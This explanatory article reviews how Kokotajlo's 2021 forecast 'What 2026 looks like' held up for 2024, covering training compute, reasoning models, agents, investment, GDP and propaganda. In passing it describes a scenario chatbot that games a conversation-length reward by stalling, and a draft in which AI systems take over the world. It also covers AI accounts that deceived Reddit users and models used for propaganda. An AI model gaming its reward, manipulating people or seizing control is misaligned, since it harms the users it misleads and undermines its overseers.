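# Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for 2024 and how they held up

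## What did the story say about 2024, and how has it been graded?

On 6 August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who studied the risks of advanced AI, posted *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about those risks takes place. The story described, year by year, how AI might develop from 2022 to 2026. OpenAI would not release ChatGPT for another fifteen months, and the best-known language model was GPT-3, which the company had released in 2020. The story became Kokotajlo's most popular post. It later helped persuade people to consider *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that he and several colleagues published in April 2025. Their summary, which Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario.

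In 2021 Kokotajlo worked for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London. He and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, another research group, organised a two-day online workshop that June, and he wrote the story for it. The plan in *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021) was for participants to write plausible histories of the future, criticise the implausible parts of each other's histories, then revise and repeat.

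Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and so on for each later year. He argued in *What 2026 looks like* that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, but real events don't unfold that way. Working forwards keeps each year consistent with the one before, but it also means that a mistake about 2023 becomes a premise of 2024. Adding detail also makes a story less likely to be entirely true. If a story contains ten claims, and each has an 80 per cent chance of coming true given the ones before it, the chance that all ten come true is about 11 per cent. Kokotajlo made the same point in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Clara Collier (2026) for the magazine *Asterisk*, where he said that a fully worked-out story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims.

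Kokotajlo presented the story as the most plausible one he knew of at that level of detail, and he expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from it. He admitted that several steps had struck him as implausible when he wrote them, but he could think of nothing better. He also challenged anyone who later held the divergence against his judgement to produce their own story from 2021 that was about as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair answer to critics with hindsight, but it is weaker as evidence of accuracy, because few people wrote such stories and the challenge could easily go unanswered.

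In a comment he added after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo said that his median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI had been about 2029, and that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI systems take over the world. The rather quiet 2024 in his story was a pause in a forecast of fast progress, so readers who took it for scepticism about AI misread him.

### The claims about 2024

The first claim concerns size. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that a neural network learns from data. The learning happens in a training run, which usually takes weeks or months on many chips. Forecasters measure a run in FLOP: one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the count covers the whole run. In the story's 2023 the biggest models have about half a trillion parameters, take a year to train and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Then growth stops. "We don't see anything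 substantially bigger," Kokotajlo wrote of 2024, and he put the largest training run at "something like 5x10^25 FLOPs", or 50 trillion trillion operations. (The text is not quite consistent here, since by 2025 the models are "trillions of parameters big already".)

Kokotajlo predicted that in 2024 companies would spend their money getting more out of the models they had, through fine-tuning and distillation, instead of training "new or bigger" models. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and distillation is training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. All later training is post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for good outputs.

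In the story, some of the apps that failed in 2023 start to work in 2024. Excitement still begins to fade, because the high hopes of the previous two years have not come true. Chatbots are fun for a certain kind of user, but companies have already won most of those users, so growth slows. The stereotype of the lonely basement-dweller whose only friend is a chatbot also dampens excitement.

The chip shortage finally starts to ease. Demand stays high, but the industry has had time to build "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). The United States and China are in "a full-on chip battle", with tariffs and export controls, which are government rules that ban or require a license for selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to certain countries. The battle hardly slows hardware progress, partly because AI now helps design chips, though that effect is still small. If AI is speeding up economic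 growth, nobody can detect it in GDP.

Kokotajlo was cautious about what the models could do on their own. A forward pass, one trip of the input through the network, gives something like a snap judgement. To get better results, developers in the story build "bureaucracies", his word for what are now usually called agent frameworks, in which several model calls pass work to one another. In some of these systems, each pass writes notes for the next. He told Collier that this was basically chain of thought, the technique behind today's reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. In the story's 2024, it works less well than people had hoped. The models get distracted and drift into gibberish, and for most tasks nobody can get consistently acceptable work from them.

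In the story, the AIs don't deceive anyone cleverly, so there are no obvious warning shots. They make dumb mistakes, and occasionally one openly pursues a wrong goal. For example, a chatbot rewarded for long conversations starts to stall, and its developers notice and change the reward.

Propaganda takes up more of the story's 2024 section than any other subject. Russia and others use language models to produce much more of it cheaply, and AI-assisted astroturfing, the faking of grassroots opinion, boosts much of the political content on Twitter and Reddit. Political campaigns train models on polling results to shift opinion "in the lead-up to Harris' election". Platforms use neural networks to scan posts for a growing list of offences, while newsfeeds and chatbots nudge users towards approved views. China pursues the same technology more enthusiastically, and its leaders bring forward their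 estimate of when they can safely annex Taiwan. After Grace objected, Kokotajlo conceded in a note that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans get their news from social media. In the story's 2024, it is still too early to tell what the effect on society will be, though a bipartisan movement of worried people is growing.

### The grading of February 2025

Jonny Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, scored the story's predictions for its first three years. Spicer, who worked at the forecasting organisation Sage, listed everything in the text that he could reasonably state as a prediction and scored each one for correctness and difficulty, using the evidence available on 24 February 2025. Correctness runs from 0 (unambiguously wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (unambiguously right). Difficulty runs from 1 (already generally known) through 2 (expert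 consensus) and 3 (speculation that follows a trend) to 5 (a prescient claim with no trend behind it).

| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Claims | Mean correctness (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The means in the last column are total points divided by the number of claims. For 2024, seven claims earned two points each and four earned one, making 18 points over 16 claims. Accuracy falls each year, which Spicer thought was unsurprising, particularly since Kokotajlo had aimed to get the general direction right, not to make concrete predictions that someone would grade. Spicer was still impressed that over half the claims were completely right, given that Kokotajlo had offered them as one way things might go.

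Spicer's own totals differ slightly from these. His column totals of 19, 8 and 6 add up to 33 claims, but his rows add up to 35. He says he recorded 33 claims himself and accepted two more found by an AI model he was testing on the same text, so he probably forgot to update the column totals. A reader who noticed the discrepancy proposed a total of 37, which is also wrong. The overall mean he reported, 1.43, does not match the rows either. These errors change the overall picture little, and they are consistent with the limited effort he put in. He spent roughly an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and looked things up only where he felt particularly unsure. After a reader told him that the model he cited in support of the FLOP figure had used less than a tenth of that computation, he replaced it with a better example.

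A larger problem is deciding what counts as one claim. Spicer ranked both "nothing substantially bigger" and the figure of 5×10^25 FLOP among the most impressive predictions in the text. These are nearly the same prediction, since a forecaster who expects no substantially bigger models will also expect no much bigger training run. If both count as right, merging them changes the 2024 score from 7 right out of 16 to 6 out of 15 and lowers the mean from 1.13 to 1.07. Splitting the long passage on propaganda into more claims could move the score further. There is no neutral way to divide the text. The usual objective measure, a Brier score, can't be used because it takes the squared gap between a forecaster's stated probabilities and what happened, and the 2021 story contains no probabilities. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer called such measures inappropriate for texts of this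 kind and defended subjective scores as still informative.

Spicer took the scoring system from a 2022 study by Arb Research of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov's mean correctness was 0.82, against 1.43 for Kokotajlo. Spicer called this comparison somewhat unfair, because Asimov was looking an average of 36 years ahead and Kokotajlo at most three and a half. Spicer also multiplied correctness by difficulty and averaged the result, getting 3.37 for Kokotajlo and 2.50 for Asimov. Dividing each of these by the mean correctness gives the average difficulty of the claims that earned the points, about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Asimov. Kokotajlo was right much more often, but on easier claims, most of them somewhere between expert consensus and the extension of a trend. Every claim that Spicer marked as plainly wrong had a difficulty of at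 least 3.

Among many forecasters a few will do well by luck, so grading only those few makes forecasting look better than it is. Karnofsky explained in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he had asked Arb to look at the three novelists because nobody could say he had picked them for having been right. Kokotajlo's story, however, was already known for its accuracy when Spicer took it up. A month earlier, a reader replying to *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* had warned Spicer about this problem and asked him to choose more or less at random among people "who are not famous for those predictions". People can still disagree about the results from an unselected sample. According to the summary in *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu went through many past predictions in detail and concluded, against both Karnofsky and Arb, that futurists'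 record is quite bad.

Spicer changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster. Lifland had not checked all of the scores carefully and did not endorse them all. There is no sign that he pushed them up, but he was not a disinterested reader, since he appeared as a co-author of *AI 2027* less than six weeks later.

### Later verdicts

Scott Alexander gave the most enthusiastic verdict in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten introducing a new scenario by Kokotajlo's team that he had helped to write. "He got it all right," Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo, though he added that the chip controls had come earlier than in the story and that the wave of AI propaganda had not come. He thought a reader who missed the date could take the text for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander also recounted that OpenAI hired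 Kokotajlo about a year after the story, and that Kokotajlo left in a public dispute in mid-2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. Alexander did not expect the team to "get as lucky as last time".

Kokotajlo reviewed the story with Collier in 2026. She found his predictions "frighteningly accurate", and he thought reality had stayed closer to the story than he had expected. He said he had reasoned from the technology of 2021 to the obvious next steps but "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He accepted that he had overestimated how fast companies could build fabs and had "basically missed" on propaganda, though he remained unsure how much propaganda goes unseen.

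In the most recent assessment, *Forecasting alpha is running out* (1 December 2026), Cleo Nardo writes that the technical forecasts held up and that the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Spicer had the same impression after skimming his own scores. Their agreement means less than it seems to, because Nardo cites Spicer's grading and the *Asterisk* interview as evidence. All these verdicts rest on one hour of scoring and the recollections of the story's author and a colleague.

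Sceptics have mostly made shorter remarks. *On AI 2027* (2025) says it is hard not to call the 2021 predictions prescient, but that many were a little off in timing or detail, and that such errors could add up in a forecast of something as near as 2027. Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter, was impressed by the story but asked whether Kokotajlo had made unusually good predictions or had paid attention to the right things when almost nobody else did and then extrapolated in fairly basic ways. Kokotajlo replied that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had found the story "about right" at the time, and that attending to the right things early is the best way he knows to make good predictions. His answer is consistent with Spicer's difficulty scores. Much of what astonished later readers was close to what a small group of insiders already believed in 2021, so part of the credit belongs to that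 group.

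## Did the largest models stop growing, and what did reasoning models change?

Kokotajlo's most checkable claim about 2024 is that the largest training run would use 5×10^25 FLOP. Developers rarely publish such figures, so testing the claim requires outside estimates. The fullest set comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models and the computation used to train them. The table gives its estimates for two leading models of 2023 and four of 2024.

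| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (×10^25 FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 | Chips and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 | Benchmark scores and hardware |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 3.6 | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 | Parameters and data |
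| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 | Chips and duration |

By these figures, Kokotajlo did very well. Gemini 1.0 Ultra matches his number exactly, and no 2024 release with a compute estimate exceeds it. His prediction also went against the trend. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and one more year of that growth from Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have reached about 2.5×10^26.

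Some of the estimates are much firmer than others. Meta published both the parameter count of Llama 3.1 405B and the amount of text it learned from, about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion comes to 3.8×10^25 operations. OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither number, so Epoch AI estimates their models' training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to scores, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute that would explain the new model's score. It then takes the median over all benchmarks. When tested on models of known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. An error of 2.2 in either direction would put GPT-4o between 1.7 and 8.4×10^25, a range that includes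 Kokotajlo's figure. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1 and the video generators Sora and Veo 2 probably passed 10^25 but gives no number for them in this list.

### Runs that began in 2024 and came out in 2025

Counting only models released in 2024 leaves out the largest training runs of that year. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok-3 in February 2025. It was the first model above 10^26 FLOP in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6×10^26 FLOP, nine times Kokotajlo's number.

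Most of that computation took place in 2024. In *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, Tom's Hardware quoted a post by Musk saying that pretraining was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2". *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights* says that pretraining ended early in January 2025 and used 10 to 15 times as much compute as Grok-2. xAI used a cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large run typically achieves some 40 per cent of that, so the cluster managed perhaps 4×10^19 a second. At that rate, ten times Grok-2's compute would take 87 days, and Epoch AI's higher figure would take 133 days. Counting back from early January puts the start between late August and mid-October 2024.

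The training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which also came out in February 2025, is less certain because Epoch AI's own estimates disagree. Its list of large models gives 6.4×10^25 FLOP, inferred from benchmark scores. But in an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that comes to between 1.2 and 5.7×10^26 FLOP, so even the low end is about twice the benchmark figure. The hardware estimate deserves more trust. Epoch AI says it has better evidence about the cluster and the dates than about the FLOP, and inferring compute from test scores gives too low a figure for a model whose scores disappointed, as GPT-4.5's did. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, also said, in a remark quoted in *GPT 4.5*, that no single cluster had enough compute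 for the run, so his team had to spread it over several.

Whether Kokotajlo was right depends on which of his sentences is judged. "We don't see anything substantially bigger" was true of the models released in 2024. But he gave 5×10^25 as "the most compute spent on a single training run", and at least one company, probably two, used several times that on a run during the year. Collier objected in 2026 that companies had trained some bigger models, despite some shift towards efficiency. Kokotajlo replied "Yep" to this and to a point about chips.

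The 2025 grading did not address the problem. Spicer first used DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, as his example for the FLOP figure, then replaced it with Grok-2, which a reader had suggested in the comments on *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. Grok-2 is a fair example of a 2024 release, but Spicer's evidence ran to 24 February 2025, a week after xAI had launched a model with about ten times as much compute.

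Kokotajlo also predicted that companies would spend their money "fine-tuning and distilling and playing around" with existing models. "Playing around" describes the spending fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and its ranges for chips, days and prices imply that the final GPT-4.5 run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. In a later Epoch AI comparison of three companies, final training runs were also a small share of such spending at each one. The prediction was less accurate about the focus on existing models, because much of the experimenting was preparation for new ones. The 2024 models in the table were also new, since Epoch AI does not list fine-tuned versions of old models separately.

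### The argument over the slowdown

In November 2024 the press began to report that bigger models were no longer much better. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg reported disappointments at Google and Anthropic as well. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. At a research conference in December he said this was because computing power keeps growing, but "we have but one internet" to supply the text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already answered the reports by posting "there is no wall" on X. OpenAI later released Orion as GPT-4.5.

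Sutskever's explanation was a shortage of data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two other explanations that don't depend on pretraining having reached a limit. The first is that companies had run out of chips and needed time to build data centres. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly what GPT-5 would have used at the old pace of growth, would have occupied about half of them for three months, while OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. The old pace was also hard to sustain, because a hundredfold increase every two years requires ten times as much capacity each year, which You called unrealistic. Even a hundredfold increase every three years requires nearly five times as much each year.

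The other explanation is that companies had found a cheaper way to improve their models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that until 2024 most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In the article's illustration, a developer can match the results of $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough, because the data are limited and the saving varies with the benchmark, but even a saving half that size would make a giant pretraining run look like a poor use of scarce chips.

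GPT-5, released in August 2025, fits this account. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT generation to use less than its predecessor. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required training data it did not yet have and experiments it had not yet run. Epoch AI predicted that the drop would be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pretraining, and further progress would then require larger training runs again.

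That forecast came true in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, as Axios reported in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling the newsletter Stratechery that it was the company's first run on that many. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that the GPUs were Nvidia's Grace Blackwells and that 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next", according to The Next Web (2026).

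None of them gave a FLOP figure or the length of the run. A Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so running 100,000 Blackwells for three months at 40 per cent of peak would use about 8×10^26 FLOP. That would exceed the 5×10^26 of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed in 2026 as the largest known run. It is also unknown how much of Astra's compute went to pretraining, although OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

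The return to larger runs counts against the idea that scaling had simply ended in 2024. It doesn't rule out the data problem, because developers may have worked around it, for example by training on text that other models generate. There is also some evidence that scale alone no longer improved models much. Transformer notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The chip and post-training explanations account for more of what happened, and they are connected, because chips were scarce and companies used them where the return was highest.

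Kokotajlo's reason for the pause was closest to the chip explanation. In his story, the long, expensive training runs of 2023 use up a significant fraction of Nvidia's output, which makes larger runs difficult. He overestimated how long training would take and, for some leading models, how much it would cost. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited by Transformer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

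### Notes-to-self that worked

The cheaper gains came from a technique that Kokotajlo had described and expected to disappoint. A language model produces one token per forward pass, and each pass takes in all the text so far, including the model's own output. Text written before the answer therefore serves as working memory, and writing more of it means more computation for the question. Since 2022, users had been getting better answers by asking models to reason step by step. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in preview in September 2024, to reason this way. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning for each problem, and training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to good answers more likely. Over many problems, the model gets better at checking its steps, breaking a problem into parts and dropping an approach that isn't working. OpenAI has published little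 more than this outline, but it did report that o1's scores rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason before answering.

The effect was largest where answers are easy to check. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average and o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which took the same approach further. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent, o3 scored 75.7 per cent with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024 attempts, which took a great deal of computing. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored about 78 per cent and o3 about 88. OpenAI now reports 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 96.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond for GPT-6 Astra.

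All this took little extra training compute. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that reasoning training for o1 and its successors added between 1 and 30 per cent to the training compute of the underlying model, presumably GPT-4o or its smaller version. The biggest advance of 2024 came from training OpenAI's existing models further. Kokotajlo had said companies would focus on this, but he didn't expect it to produce results so soon.

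He was too slow on timing, but by less than a year, which is a small error in a forecast made three years ahead. His description was fair for the first eight months of 2024, because developers had been chaining model calls together since 2023 and the results often went in circles. After September it no longer held for mathematics, science and programming, where the longer chains were the ones that got hard problems right. He predicted that the fashion in 2025 would be to make models "run longer" before answering. That described the year well, but the fashion had started a few months earlier.

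Kokotajlo predicted the two main parts of the mechanism, a model that reads its own notes and reinforcement learning to make the notes useful, but he got the details wrong. In *What 2026 looks like*, the models run inside bureaucracies that experts keep redesigning by trial and error, and the breakthrough of 2025 comes from training such a system to play the board game Diplomacy. o1 was a single model that wrote one long chain of thought, and training supplied most of the organisation that Kokotajlo had expected people to build. He told Collier that he had been "thinking too simplistically" about games, and that the agents of 2025 came instead from training on mathematics, coding and web-research problems.

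### How reliable were the agents?

Kokotajlo predicted that in 2024 it would not yet be possible, for most tasks, to get a bureaucracy "to do OK all the time". This was one of his safest claims, and it was correct. In April 2024 a team led by researchers at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on an ordinary computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. The agent uses the mouse and keyboard, and a script checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. People completed about 72 per cent of the tasks, while the best agent completed 12 per cent. Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 15 per cent that October, or 22 per cent when allowed more steps.

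By September 2026 OpenAI was using a successor test, OSWorld 2.0, and reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes per task. The tasks are different and this score includes partial credit, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The scores still show that agents went from failing most short computer tasks to getting through most of the work in long ones. Agents remain some way from being "OK all the time". On AutomationBench, one of OpenAI's tests of professional work, Astra scored 41.4 per cent, against 18.1 per cent for the company's previous leading model.

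It still takes work to keep models from losing track of what they are doing, the fault Kokotajlo had in mind. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long programming jobs earlier models compressed the record into a summary, which could leave out why a fix had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can now keep notes as it works and search the older text for anything the notes leave out.

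## Did excitement about AI fade, and which harms appeared?

Unreliable agents gave people a reason to be disappointed in 2024, and for a few months investors seemed to be losing patience, much as Kokotajlo had predicted. In June the bank Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, in which its head of equity research, Jim Covello, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve to justify about a trillion dollars of planned spending. The same month David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia estimated that the industry needed $600 billion a year in revenue. He doubled Nvidia's expected annual sales of data-centre chips, about $150 billion, to cover the other costs of the data centres, then doubled the result so that the companies using the chips could earn a normal profit margin. OpenAI's revenue was running at $3.4 billion a year.

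On 5 August the Nasdaq fell 3.4 per cent, and some commentators thought an AI bubble was bursting. The immediate causes were a weak American jobs report and a rise in Japanese interest rates, which pushed investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen to sell. Prices recovered within weeks, and the Nasdaq ended the year almost 29 per cent up. Doubts returned in November with the reports that bigger models were disappointing, but investment kept growing. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent more than $200 billion on capital investment in 2024, much of it for AI, up from about $150 billion the year before. Private investment in generative AI rose by about 19 per cent to $33.9 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

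### ChatGPT's users

Kokotajlo's claim that companies would already have won most chatbot users was less accurate. The table shows OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT and the average monthly growth since the previous figure.

| Date | Weekly users (millions) | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 | – |
| August 2024 | 200 | 7% |
| December 2024 | 300 | 14% |
| October 2025 | 800 | 10% |
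| February 2026 | 900 | 2.5% |
| September 2026 | 1,200 | 4% |

The figures up to August 2024 come from Engadget's *ChatGPT has doubled its weekly active users to 200 million*, and the December figure comes from PYMNTS (2024). The later rows come from OpenAI (2025), CTV News and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI reported the last number as total users, so it may not be strictly comparable to the others.

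Growth sped up during 2024. At the end of that year, ChatGPT had only a quarter of the users it would have in September 2026, so nobody had "mostly captured" the market. Growth slowed in the winter of 2025–26. According to CTV News, OpenAI faced stronger competition and passed a billion users later in 2026 than it had first expected. Kokotajlo's figure for 2026 was too low. He told Collier that he had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by then, a level that ChatGPT alone reached in 2024.

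One defence of the claim is that Kokotajlo was writing about chatbots that people talk to for fun. That market was much smaller. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, had about 20 million monthly users in 2024. But he missed the separate boom in chatbots for homework, office work and programming.

Kokotajlo predicted a stereotype of the lonely user as a basement-dweller who naively thinks the chatbot is conscious. A darker version of this stereotype appeared. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. From then on, much of the public discussion treated such users as victims of a product. There is no sign in the user figures that this put other people off.

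Revenue grew even faster than the number of users. According to New York Times reporting quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI expected ChatGPT to bring in $2.7 billion in 2024, up from $700 million in 2023, and expected total company revenue of $3.7 billion. It also expected to lose about $5 billion (Fortune, 2025), so investors had reason to doubt. Demand was strong, though. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money even on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it much more than the company had expected. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, more than expert forecasters had expected even by the end of that year, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

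In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer wrote that two passages seemed "most off" to him, the one on hype and users and the one on new chip factories. Kokotajlo deserves a little credit for predicting disappointment, since plenty of people had expected working AI assistants by 2024 and did not get them. However, almost every heavily promoted technology disappoints somebody, so this part of the prediction was easy. It was harder to predict whether disappointment would cool the excitement for some time. In *What 2026 looks like*, the hype only "starts to grow again" in 2026. The real doubts of 2024 lasted for parts of a summer and an autumn, and investment rose throughout.

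### Too small to detect in GDP

Kokotajlo's prediction that any effect of AI on GDP would be too small to detect was better supported. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Goldman Sachs interviewed for its sceptical report, estimated that AI would raise American productivity by about 0.66 per cent over ten years. That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, in an economy that grew by 2.8 per cent in 2024. He started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all work. He then multiplied this share by an average cost saving of 14.4 per cent.

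Acemoglu's estimate leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, and many economists think it is too low. Goldman Sachs's economists expected productivity to rise 9 per cent over ten years, with most of the gain coming later, so the disagreement matters little for 2024.

Surveys of workers point to a larger early effect. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 39 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted only between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours. In a 2025 follow-up published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, they and a colleague estimated from workers' reports of time saved that generative AI might have raised productivity by 1.1 per cent since late 2022. The estimate depends on workers judging their savings correctly and spending the saved time on more work. Even if it is right, the gain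 is about half a percentage point a year, which is too small for economists to have distinguished from everything else that affects productivity.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through the economy, and mentioned that his story had no GDP growth from AI even in 2026. The GDP prediction may have held up better than he thinks, since Todd wrote in October 2026 that large effects on GDP and employment had still not appeared.

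### Propaganda and the 2024 elections

Kokotajlo expected propaganda to include cheap posts from fake accounts and an extended form of A/B testing, in which publishers show readers different versions of a headline and keep the one that gets more clicks. AI would write the versions, and some operators would optimize for opinions instead of clicks. They would poll people who had seen the content and train the model to produce whatever "pushes people towards opinion X, on average". Social media companies would train newsfeeds to make users less likely to post something censorable in the next 48 hours. Chatbots would get part of their training reward for persuading users to hold "better views".

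In Kokotajlo's story, Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election. She lost to Donald Trump, but her candidacy was a good guess, since she was vice-president in 2021 and Joe Biden was the Democratic candidate until July 2024. Kokotajlo mentioned her victory only in passing and gave no argument for it, so the prediction is weak evidence about his judgement.

More than sixty countries held national elections in 2024, and several groups looked for AI fakes in them. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral fakes during the British general election, and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes that *Wired* had collected from around the world. The makers of 39 had not intended to deceive anyone, and most of the deceptive ones could have been imitated cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content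 made up less than 1 per cent of the election misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms. The best-known American case was a robocall in January 2024, in which an AI copy of Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary.

These counts are a poor test of the story because they cover only fakes that somebody noticed, mostly images, audio and video. Kokotajlo wrote mainly about text, and a fake account's post about immigration looks like a real person's. OpenAI can see part of this activity when propagandists use its models, and its first report, in May 2024, described five covert operations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that none of them scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which runs from posts that never leave one community to campaigns that provoke violence or a change of policy. Some operators used ChatGPT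 to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Russia and others did use language models to produce propaganda cheaply, as Kokotajlo had predicted, but the operations that OpenAI caught reached almost no one.

More successful operations may have escaped notice. Researchers at the University of Zurich showed that an operation could go undetected on Reddit, one of the two sites Kokotajlo had named. Starting in November 2024, they secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98 per cent of the forum's real users, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). The forum learned about the experiment only when the researchers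 disclosed it.

Kokotajlo conceded that AI propaganda had happened on a smaller scale than he had feared, but he told Collier that he had "huge error bars" on its effect. He said that the effect could be negligible or as big as he had predicted without anyone realising, and that the people who run bot farms do not publish papers. Collier added that the platforms probably have relevant data but that Twitter does not share it. Without evidence of the effect's size, the prediction about bots should not be called plainly false or counted as a success.

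Kokotajlo was more clearly wrong about censorship. He told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be on the left and to be using moderation to influence public debate, and he assumed they would keep doing so with better AI. Instead, using moderation this way became "uncool". Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and cut back its moderation, and Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025. The technology for the censorship in his story existed, but the political trend he had expected to continue reversed.

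### Persuasive in experiments

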